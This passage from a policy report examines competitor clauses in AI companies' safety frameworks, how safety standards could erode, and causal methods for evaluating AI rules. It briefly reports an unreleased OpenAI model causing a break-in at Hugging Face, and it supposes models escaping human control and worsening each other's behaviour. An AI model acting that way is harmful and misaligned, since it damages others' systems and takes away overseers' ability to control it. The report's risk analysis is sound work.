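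Comparison with competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk.

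These promises depend on evidence that Anthropic expects it will often lack. When evidence is missing, OpenAI's strict safeguards stay in place, because OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done before relaxing them, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to one.

According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was also rewriting its framework. Anyone who cites the competitor clause should therefore give its date, April 2025, and check the newest version. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day as the announcement, OpenAI said that stronger safeguards had become more urgent because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach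 the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities.

The break-in shows a limit of comparing released products. An unreleased OpenAI model caused the break-in, and the damage would have been the same even if a competitor had already been selling an equally capable model.

### The argument for taking competitors into account

Suppose 100 people a year try to use a company's model for cyberattacks, and its safeguards stop all of them. If 95 then switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, the company has prevented only 5 attempts. It still pays for the safeguards, and its filters still sometimes block honest users by mistake. This reasoning applies the claim that others will do it anyway to safeguards instead of models.

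The argument for measuring a model's risk against competitors' models is strong for some safeguards. If anyone can download a model, protecting an equally capable one from theft achieves little. Google DeepMind applies this reasoning to its security recommendations, which it says have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewrite, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to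 weaken their own commitments.

### What a company must establish first

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds must show that the competitor's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that the competitor's model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

It is difficult for a company to show how its model's risk compares with that of a competitor's model. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Competitors also keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model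 from outside won't reveal all of them.

Mistakes are more likely when a company has more competitors, because one careless competitor is enough to justify lowering safeguards. Suppose a company compares itself with eight others that are all as careful as it is, and each comparison has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rating the competitor as careless. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 percent. Commercial pressure could raise that chance further, since a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to accept the mistake.

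Even if the company is right about its competitor, total misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three, assuming that the models are equally capable:

| Condition | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| Attackers know about the competitor's unsafe model | Its dangerous capabilities may not be public |
| They can switch to it easily | It may need more computing power or technical skill |
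| Using both models together gives them no advantage | The models may have different strengths |

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Suppose again that a company's safeguards stop 100 attackers a year, but only 70 know about the competitor's unsafe model, and 90 percent of those can switch to it. Then 63 attacks go ahead. If the company removes its safeguards, all 100 go ahead, an increase of 59 percent. If each attack has a 2 percent chance of success, expected successes rise from 1.26 to 2. If access to both models raises that chance to 3 percent for the 63 attackers who can use both, expected successes rise to (63 × 0.03) + (37 × 0.02) = 2.63, more than twice the 1.26 expected with the safeguards in place.

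The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging a suicidal user, because these harms grow with the number of people who use unsafe models. If two companies have the same number of users and their models cause accidents at the same rate without safeguards, the second company to remove its safeguards doubles the number of accidents. Its users would not otherwise have sought out the other company's unsafe model.

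Loss of control is similar. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes could be nearly 2 percent. Escaped models might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

### How standards could erode

Competitor clauses could lower standards across the industry even if every company judged its competitors correctly. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen quickly, with one company abandoning a safeguard and the others following to avoid losing business. It could also happen slowly, with each company accepting a small increase in risk and nobody noticing the combined increase.

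OpenAI's conditions partly address the fast version. The company must show that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose two companies each block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 40 percent. If the first two had to remain more protective than the third, they could weaken their safeguards to 41 percent, but competition between them could not push either below 40. The third company would still set the minimum, so if it dropped to 20 percent, the minimum would drop too.

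The condition on overall risk could prevent most of this decline, but that depends on what "meaningfully" means, which OpenAI does not quantify. An increase in risk could be small compared with the risk its competitors already create but large by other standards.

Public acknowledgement would help outsiders notice, but companies have a poor record of making such acknowledgements. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts failed to identify 64 percent of material changes under a strict standard and 30 percent under a lenient one. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The study covers all kinds of commitments and doesn't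 show that competition caused the weakening, but it does suggest that someone outside the company needs to check whether it announces changes as promised.

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones. Its GAMAB principle (French initials for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a railway company can't use the least safe line in Europe as its standard. Under a competitor clause, the standard is instead the model with the weakest safeguards.

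GAMAB also seems to fit replacements better than additions. If a new signalling system replaces an old one and is equally safe, total risk stays the same. A new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, so it can match the safest of them and still add to total risk.

### Small increases that add up

The slow version is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose each release is 5 percent riskier than the one before, and every company considers 5 percent acceptable. After ten releases:

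1.05^10 = 1.63

After ten releases, each 5 percent riskier than the last, risk is 63 percent higher than at the start, although nobody approved an increase of more than 5 percent. If five companies took turns releasing two models each, each company would have added only about 10 percent (1.05^2 = 1.1025). A company that wanted to release a model 63 percent riskier than its competitors' might face objections, but it could reach the same level of risk by releasing smaller upgrades more often.

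Risk also grows with the number of models, even if none is riskier than the last. If ten models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6 percent

The tenth model adds only 0.9 points, and its developer could truthfully report that figure. If all ten models shared one flaw and always failed together, the total would be 1 percent and the tenth model would add nothing. Real models use similar methods, so the tenth probably adds between 0 and 0.9 points.

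An example from an online forum shows that a marginal risk can look small even when the total risk is enormous. In the example, three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 10 percent chance of being safe, in which case it prevents any later disaster, and a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of extinction | Added by the last developer |
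|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer contributes only 2.88 points of the 89.28 percent total, mostly because the other two are so likely to succeed that little risk is left to add. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of success instead of 80 percent, the total would be 12.8 percent and the third would contribute 4.1 points, almost a third of it. The 2.88-point increase is therefore a poor reason for reassurance when the risk from the other two is already so high.

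The example also assumes that all three developers are equally careless. Suppose instead that the third is as likely as the others to finish first but has a 50 percent chance of building a safe AI. Adding it lowers the chance of extinction from 86.4 to 76.1 percent, because it sometimes wins a race that a more careless developer would have won. This is the strongest argument for a careful company to stay at the frontier. However, the example leaves out that a third competitor might make the other two hurry. An agreement that stopped all three would also reduce the risk to zero.

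### A fixed-date baseline

One remedy is to measure every model against the technology of a fixed year. If the limit were 25 percent above the risk before the first of the ten releases, the fifth release would exceed it (1.05^5 = 1.28), even though it was only 5 percent riskier than the fourth. Companies could no longer avoid the limit by splitting an upgrade into smaller steps.

Anthropic already uses this kind of baseline for one threshold. It asks whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The same policy therefore uses a pre-AI baseline to judge what a model can do and a post-AI comparison that may help justify going ahead.

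A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. Testers need people who work without newer AI, which is difficult once it is built into ordinary software. Society's defences also change, so a capability that was dangerous in 2023 may do less harm after hospitals have repaired their systems. Although a fixed baseline shows how far risk has risen, it can't show how much difference one company's decision would make. In the laboratory example, the new model has a marginal risk of 2.7 points compared with 2023, but 2.5 of those points would remain if the company cancelled the release and everyone used its competitor's model.

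### Absolute and marginal risk together

Reporting both the total risk and the increase over competitors' models would solve part of this. In the laboratory example, the company would report that a team using its model has a 4.2 percent chance of success, 0.2 percentage points more than with the competitor's model. A reader could then see that the release changes little and that the situation is dangerous anyway.

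Anthropic's policy comes closest to this. In it, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it thinks its marginal contribution is small. But the company doesn't have to give a number, and it judges for itself whether the industry's risk is high. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Disclosure also doesn't limit what a company does, so a company could report every year that total risk was too high and that its own share was small.

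### A limit on total risk

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), established risk management aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level. That requires someone to decide what is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

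A limit on the whole industry's risk would force companies to be stricter when a competitor is careless, whereas a competitor clause lets them relax. Suppose a government allowed a total disaster risk of 1 percent a year from ten models. If the risks were independent and equally shared, each model could have a risk of about 0.1 percent. If one careless company's model had a risk of 0.6 percent, the other nine would have to share the remaining 0.4 percent, or about 0.04 percent each.

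That keeps total risk under control, but it is unfair to the nine careful companies and rewards the careless one. A workable limit would therefore need an authority that could make the careless company improve or withdraw its model, along with sector-wide monitoring to estimate total risk. Anthropic thinks outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its industry recommendations.

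Companies can set partial limits without waiting for such an authority. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose one for open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Developers would compare a release with existing tools and closed models. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, and one well below them would need only light measures.

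On its own, this rule would loosen over time. A model that needed thorough testing this year could need very little next year, only because closed models had improved. The comparison could also understate the danger, because a closed model with strong safeguards gives attackers less help than an equally capable one they can download and modify. And nobody can recall an open-weight model, so each release could permanently raise the baseline that other companies use.

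Tse and colleagues partly address this by adding "red lines", outcomes they consider unacceptable in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer would suspend any release that crossed one, whatever competitors had done. They also ask developers to review regularly whether small increases in risk have added up. The red lines could hold even if every competitor lowered its safeguards, but only if developers don't loosen them when a competitor crosses one first.

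## Testing the baseline after a measure takes effect

Once a measure is in force, an assessor can observe what happens under it but must still estimate what would have happened without it. Some places, companies or products will have continued without the measure, and their outcomes are evidence of what would have happened to the rest.

### Comparing changes in two groups

Suppose AI incidents in a country fall from 50 in the year before a new rule to 42 in the year after. Over the same period, incidents in a group of similar countries without the rule rise from 50 to 56. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

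effect = (42 − 50) − (56 − 50) = −8 − 6 = −14

The method assumes that incidents would have followed the same trend in both groups if the rule had not been introduced. On that assumption, the country would have had 56 incidents without the rule, so the estimated effect is a fall of 14. A before-and-after comparison gives a fall of only 8.

The comparison assumes that, without the rule, incidents would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries, even if the groups started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the groups changed by the same amount in earlier years. If both groups had 32, 40 and 50 incidents in the three years before the rule, the assumption looks reasonable. It could still fail if, say, a criminal gang began to target only the countries without the rule in the year it started.

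The assessor also has to define "alike." Suppose incidents in the other countries had risen from 100 to 112, an increase of 12 incidents, or 12 percent. Adding 12 incidents to the original 50 gives a no-action figure of 62, while adding 12 percent gives 56, so the estimated effect is either −20 or −14. Percentages usually make more sense when the groups differ in size, but the assessor should choose the method before seeing the results.

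Counts this small also vary a lot by chance. If incidents happen independently, the standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the four counts, √(50 + 42 + 50 + 56), or about 14. The 95 percent range then runs from about 42 incidents prevented to 14 caused, so the rule may have had no effect. With ten times as many incidents in each group, the estimate would be 140 prevented, with a range of about 53 to 227.

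### Weighted comparisons and earlier trends

When no single country has a similar history, synthetic control combines several unaffected cases, weighted so that their average follows the affected case before the measure. Suppose one country had 24, 30 and 40 incidents in the three years before the rule, and another had 56, 70 and 80. Three-quarters of the first plus a quarter of the second gives 32, 40 and 50, which matches the country with the rule. If the two countries have 48 and 88 incidents in the year after the rule takes effect, the same weights give a no-action figure of 58.

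Neither country has to move in parallel with the affected one, but the combination of the two has to match the affected country's past and would have to keep matching that country if there were no rule. Running both methods is a useful check. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used both for countries where a petition site gave users access to AI, and the results were consistent.

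Extending the earlier trend needs no comparison group, so it may be the only option for a treaty that every country joins. But the trend can be extended in more than one way. If incidents rose from 32 to 40 to 50, the next count could be 60 (another 10 incidents) or about 63 (another 25 percent).

| Method | No-action figure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | 50 | −8 |
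| Difference-in-differences | 56 | −14 |
| Synthetic control | 58 | −16 |
| Trend, adding 10 incidents | 60 | −18 |
| Trend, adding 25 percent | 62.5 | −20.5 |

Extrapolating the trend gives the largest estimated effects here because growth also slowed in the countries without the rule, and a method that uses data from only one country counts that slowdown as an effect of the rule. The estimate also depends on the years chosen, as METR's three doubling times showed.

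### A deepfake law and the limits of small samples

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, applied synthetic control to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down a week later. They treated the two events as one and followed three other sites for 48 weeks. For each site, they built the comparison from sections on other sexual content.

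Deepfake activity rose above the comparison on all three sites. One had about 737 more posts a week than expected, and a request board on 4chan had about 3,294 more. On the third, posts in the AI-generated section rose by about 103 a week, while two related sections showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that activity mostly moved instead of stopping. An assessor who had counted posts only on MrDeepfakes would have recorded a complete success. However, the design can't separate the law's effect from the shutdown's.

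To see whether chance could explain such a gap, researchers run placebo tests. They treat each unaffected section as if it were the target and measure how far it departs from its own synthetic comparison, adjusting for how closely the two matched before the event. If the real target departs most among N sections, the p-value (the chance of ranking first if the event had no effect) is 1/N. The 4chan test had only 10 usable sections, so its p-value could not fall below 0.1, however large the effect.

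The frontier has too few AI developers for a permutation test to reach the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. If a rule covered one of six leading developers, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 20 developers.

On the first site, the number of posts began to diverge from the comparison in mid-March, weeks before the House vote. Users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to the UK's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on 16 March. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the event's start back to that date and found a similar gap of about 763 posts a week. Assessors of AI rules could do the same when developers act early, although an earlier start date doesn't show which law the developers were reacting to.

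### Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block later that month. The block is still one of the best natural experiments in AI policy because it was sudden and covered only one country, although the models of that time were far weaker than today's.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used difference-in-differences to study how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after. They found no significant overall effect on output, though Italian users resolved fewer reported problems.

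Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 1.9 percentage points, from a base of roughly 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky then tested two false dates, one a week earlier and one just before Easter 2022, and found almost no effect at either.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block and reached a different answer. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent. They argue that a four-day window is too short because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, but a longer window also gives unrelated events more time to affect one country and not the others. The two studies also used different comparison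 countries and measures of output, so the length of the window may not explain the whole disagreement.

Even a single team can change its answer. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported a significant drop in software releases over the first two business days, followed by a quick recovery. They later replaced that version, but a government could already have acted on its result in April 2023.

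Some Italians evaded the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location. The estimates therefore measure the block's effect with some people evading it. If a fifth of the developers had kept their access and been unaffected, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of 8 percent among the others.

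These studies measure a cost of the block but not its intended benefit. Washington University in St. Louis' *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes research on Italian companies' share values that has the same limitation. The authority acted to protect privacy, so an evaluation would also need to estimate how much privacy the block protected.

The United States created a similar opportunity in 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an official letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Researchers could compare users abroad with users in the United States, but the model came back with tighter guardrails, so conditions after the interruption differed from those before it. No known study examines this interruption.

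### Export controls and Chinese AI

Export controls have attracted more causal research than any other measure discussed here, although most of it concerns trade and companies. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under four waves of US controls with products and destinations outside them. The controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21 percent. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls.

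The second result shows why the choice of comparison group matters. If Bonnet and colleagues had treated Japanese or European equipment exports as an unaffected group, they would have mistaken China's switch to new suppliers for normal growth. Any estimate of lost US exports would then have been too high.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied companies on the US government's Entity List. Suppliers generally need a licence to sell US technology to these companies. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. The data don't show whether listed firms set up new companies to get around the restrictions, so some of the apparent decline may be business that moved to those companies. The sample also covers many industries. The paper cites several studies in which listing increased firms'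 innovation, so a company may make technical progress even as it shrinks.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured an activity closer to AI development. They counted how often developers copied GitHub projects related to language models in the weeks around four US policy events. Copies rose by 0.143 per project per week in China and by 0.012 in the United States, a difference of 0.131. They also subtracted the China–US difference for other kinds of software to remove changes that affected all Chinese programming.

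Jin and colleagues rightly describe this as an association. They inferred each developer's country from the hour of day, which can't separate Chinese developers from others awake at the same time. A popular model released in the same weeks could also have caused part of the rise.

None of these results shows how capable Chinese models would have been without the controls, and no known study gives a causal estimate. The available assessments rest on judgement. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the restrictions on chipmaking tools significantly slowed China's chip industry, but that the restrictions on chips did not prevent China from developing highly competitive models.

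Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the gap between US and Chinese AI narrowed while they were in force. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the controls helped, because it leaves out how the gap would have changed without them. If the gap shrank from 12 months to 6 but would have shrunk to 3 without the controls, they preserved 3 months of the US lead. If it would have stayed at 12, they shortened the lead by 6 months.

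Controls can also change the data researchers use to judge them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their machines. The paper finds little effect on the coverage of its database, which included between 10 and 20 percent of Chinese computing performance throughout the period. But a drop in coverage from 20 to 10 percent would halve the recorded total even if the number of machines stayed the same.

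### SB 53, the code of practice and counts of compliance

We know of no causal study of California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act's code of practice, though one may exist. Compliance is easier to measure than causal effects. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for violating its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

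The number of frameworks doesn't show what SB 53 changed. According to the act's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the major developers had "already voluntarily" adopted them. Suppose 10 of 12 developers had frameworks before the law and all 12 have them afterwards. The two new ones might have appeared anyway. But Zhu found that companies mostly weakened their commitments when they revised them, so some of the original 10 frameworks might have disappeared or become weaker without the law.

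SB 53 also requires confidential quarterly reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders can hardly confirm that what a developer chooses to disclose is accurate. A regulator might receive every report on time even if the risk is rising.

Companies that sign the EU code may already be more careful than those that don't, which also weakens a comparison between the two groups. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found a similar pattern at one company, where software developers who took up AI tools early had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they started. The study therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

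Staggered difference-in-differences suits measures that start at different times in different places, as state AI laws do, but these laws mostly cover the same few developers. The largest developers will already have been following California's SB 53 when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, so the comparison could at best show what New York's law added.

### When the comparison group is affected too

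Many companies release the same model worldwide and may apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere because separate versions are expensive to maintain. Suppose each group in the first example would have had 56 incidents without the rule, but developers responded to it by adding the same safeguards in every country, and incidents fell to 42 in each group. Difference-in-differences would give an effect of zero, although the rule had prevented 14 incidents in each group.

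Displacement causes the opposite error. Suppose both groups would have had 52 incidents, and the rule prevents 6 and moves another 4 abroad. The country with the rule then has 42 and the others have 56, as in the first example. The estimate is again 14 incidents prevented, but the total has fallen by only 6. Because the four counts are the same in both cases, the assessor needs evidence about what developers did, such as whether the same safeguards appeared in other countries on the same day.

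For catastrophes, there may be no events to compare with the baseline. If the yearly risk without a measure is 2 percent, it would take 149 years without a catastrophe to reject that figure at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the measure had halved the risk to 1 percent, the chance of going that long without a catastrophe would be only 22 percent.

Near misses are more common than disasters and can be counted instead, but only if the measure doesn't change how often such incidents become disasters. Counting near misses would overstate the benefit of a rule that prevented minor accidents but didn't affect the most dangerous projects. It would understate the benefit of a rule that made serious accidents easier to contain, because the near misses would continue.

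### Scoring the original forecast

Even when no country or company makes a good comparison group, the assessor can test the baseline forecast. This requires a dated public record, made before the measure took effect, of the predicted numbers, their ranges and the assumptions behind them. The record should also contain forecasts, based on the same assumptions, of things the measure can't affect. For a national licence rule, these might include worldwide chip production or incidents involving older models that the rule doesn't cover.

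In the first version of the licence example, the assessor forecast 80 incidents without the rule, and 60 happened with it. Suppose the same record also forecast 40 incidents from older models, counted separately, and there were only 35. The forecast was too high where the rule had no influence, so it was probably too high elsewhere:

revised no-action figure = 80 × (35 ÷ 40) = 70

The estimated effect falls from 20 incidents prevented to 10. This correction assumes that the forecast was wrong by the same proportion in both parts. If incidents from older models fell only because users had switched to newer ones, the original forecast of 80 might still be right, or even too low. Without evidence on whether this happened, the assessor should report both estimates.

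The assessor should also score each assumption separately, because errors can cancel, as they nearly did in the three-year licence example. If there are 25 percent more projects outside the rule than forecast, but each does 20 percent less harm than forecast, total harm still matches the forecast (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

Assessors should also check their ranges. If an assessor gives 80 percent ranges for ten quantities, about eight of the results should fall inside them. If only four do, the ranges were probably too narrow, since well-judged ranges with independent errors would produce that result less than 1 percent of the time. But AI forecasts often share an assumption, such as the growth of computing power, so a single mistake could push several results out of range together. In either case, the assessor should widen the range around the measure's effect.

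In January 2027, anyone will be able to compare Kumar and Manning's worldwide forecast of the number of large models at the end of 2026 with the actual count. A count below the forecast could mean either that they overestimated growth or that regulation discouraged releases. A forecast split by country would have made it easier to tell which.

A revised baseline must not be based on the outcome that the measure was meant to change. An assessor who sees 60 incidents and concludes from that count that about 60 would have happened anyway has assumed that the measure had no effect. Publishing the original baseline beside the revised one, with the reason for each change, lets readers check for this error.

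A revision also changes the baseline for later years. The forecast of 80 incidents was based on growth of 60 percent from the previous year's 50, while the revised figure of 70 implies growth of 40 percent. If the growth rate is the same in both years, the revision lowers the second year's no-action figure from 128 to 98, so the correction grows from 10 incidents in the first year to 30 in the second.

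## Writing down a baseline and judging a published one

An assessor can score a baseline later only if someone wrote it down in detail at the start. The California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), a form for regulations with large economic effects, has a space for a "Description of the agency's baseline" but leaves much of the content to the agency. For a frontier AI measure, the description needs at least eight entries.

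### The baseline statement

The table fills in the eight entries for the three-year licence example.

| Entry | Licence example | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Decision assessed | Whether the government adopts a licence rule for large training runs | Does the scenario treat as fixed anything that this government could change? |
| Laws and promises assumed | Existing laws, with the compliance the assessor expects; voluntary safeguards only in a second case | Which of these could start, expire or fail in court during the period, and do companies keep the promises? |
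| Outcome and horizon | Expected harm from the training runs of the next three years | Would another outcome or a longer period reverse the result? |
| Capability forecast | 10, 13 and 17 runs without the rule, each with 1 unit of expected harm | Which years of data does the growth rate come from, and what links capability to harm? |
| Unapproved development | 6 unlicensed runs under the rule, each with 1.2 units | Does illegal conduct appear in both scenarios, except where the rule changes it? |
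| Other measures counted | None; the cloud rule is not yet law | What would the licence rule add if the cloud rule passed first? |
| Ranges | An effect of 20.8 units, or 16 to 22.4 depending on how many runs stay hidden | Which assumption moves the result most, and does the range allow for it? |
| Review date | One year after the rule starts | What evidence would make the assessor change the baseline? |

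Comparing entries often reveals more than checking each alone. In this statement, the range of 16 to 22.4 units reflects only uncertainty about hidden runs. The effect in the second case, where developers adopt safeguards without the rule, is 12.8 units, which is outside that range. A reviewer should send the statement back, even though every number in it is correct.

A mistake in describing the decision is the hardest to repair. If the assessor of a federal pre-emption act describes the decision as "whether to regulate AI nationally", the scenario may leave out the state laws, and careful work on the other seven entries won't correct the omission.

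The outcome entry may need several figures. Whittington points out that an analyst who wants to know how a flood rule affects different income groups has to forecast each group's flood risk without the rule. Similarly, a government that wants to know whether a licence rule protects small hospitals as well as large ones needs a no-action figure for each size group.

The statement should also avoid the phrase "costs of inaction", which Whittington shows can have at least three meanings. In the one-year licence example, there were 50 incidents last year, and this year there would be 80 without the rule and 60 with it. The cost of inaction could be the 20 incidents the rule would prevent, the rise of 30 from last year without the rule, or all 80 incidents. A minister who implies that the rule would prevent all 80 overstates its effect fourfold.

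Some entries would be better if agencies shared them. OMB gives US agencies common guidance on discount rates, which convert future costs and benefits into present values. Whittington thinks it should also insist on common assumptions about economic growth and technological innovation. For AI, the obvious assumption to share is the capability forecast. If the export-control agency assumes that time horizons double every 89 days and the licensing authority assumes 196 days, nobody can sensibly compare their results. But an error in a shared forecast would distort every assessment. Agencies could reduce that risk by also sharing high and low alternatives to the central forecast.

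### Picking a baseline to get a result

Whittington warns that an analyst may choose the baseline that gives the desired answer rather than the most likely forecast. Someone who wants a regulation to pass can choose a baseline that makes its benefits look large or its costs look small, and an opponent can do the reverse.

The licence example shows how easily the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose the rule's costs are equivalent to 15 units of harm. If the analyst assumes 40 units of harm without the rule, the rule prevents 20.8 units and is worth adopting. If the analyst assumes that developers would adopt safeguards anyway, harm without the rule is 32 units, and the rule prevents only 12.8, which is less than its costs. Both assumptions are defensible, so a reader who sees only one calculation has no reason to suspect that the conclusion depends on the baseline.

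Whittington recommends making several dynamic baselines standard practice, because they draw attention to the assumptions. He claims only that this reduces the risk of bias "to some extent". His caution is justified, because the analyst still chooses the baselines. Readers tend to take the middle one as the best estimate, so the analyst can change their impression by adding an extreme case. With baselines of 30, 32 and 40 units, the middle is 32, and the licence rule fails. If the analyst drops the 30 and adds 50, the middle is 40, and the rule passes.

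Many baselines can also leave a decision-maker with no answer. Three growth rates, three detection rates and two assumptions about voluntary promises give 18 results, some for the rule and some against. An official who wanted to adopt the rule anyway could find a result to support it. Varying everything at once also makes it hard to see which assumptions make the results differ. Whittington separates uncertainty about the baseline from uncertainty about the regulation's effect and about the values used in the calculation, such as the discount rate. An assessor can vary one of these at a time while keeping the same central case.

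It also helps to work out which baseline would change the decision. If harm under the licence rule is 19.2 units and the costs are equivalent to 15, then:

break-even harm without the rule = 19.2 + 15 = 34.2 units

The rule is worthwhile if harm without it would exceed 34.2 units. The government can then debate whether harm would exceed that level instead of choosing among 18 results. That question is still hard, and the break-even point changes if an assumption about the baseline also changes harm under the rule.

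### A test that could not change the ranking

Testing options against several baselines can look more rigorous than it is. In *Baselines*, a 2012 paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ellig and Broughel praise the US Department of Transportation's analysis of a 2011 proposal on electronic devices that record drivers' working hours. The department compared three versions of the rule against three baselines. The second and third allowed for different outcomes of another regulation on drivers' hours that the department was still considering.

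| Who would need a device | Net benefit, baseline 1 ($ million) | Baseline 2 | Baseline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who keep paper records | 715 | 799 | 859 |
| Those drivers and nearly all passenger carriers | 654 | 738 | 798 |
| Every operation subject to limits on hours | 334 | 418 | 478 |

Ellig and Broughel note that the narrowest version is best under every baseline. But moving to the second baseline adds exactly $84 million to each of the three versions, and moving to the third adds exactly $144 million, so the ranking can't change. Perhaps the other regulation would have affected all three versions equally, or perhaps the department applied a single adjustment to them all. Either way, the table is decent evidence that the rule was worth having, but almost no evidence that the choice between versions would hold under other baselines.

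For AI, an alternative baseline is useful if it could affect the options differently. For example, an assessor comparing a ban with a licence rule should include a baseline with high foreign capacity, which would weaken the ban more than the licence rule.

### How US agencies scored

Poor baselines were common in US regulation from 2008 to 2010. Ellig and Broughel report that Mercatus Center reviewers scored the baselines in analyses of federal rules from those years on a scale of 0 to 5, and the average was 2.4. About a quarter of the 72 rules scored zero or one. Four scored zero because the baseline was missing or unclear, and 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence. The 72 exclude rules that carry out federal spending or revenue programmes, which averaged only 1.2 in 2008 and 2009.

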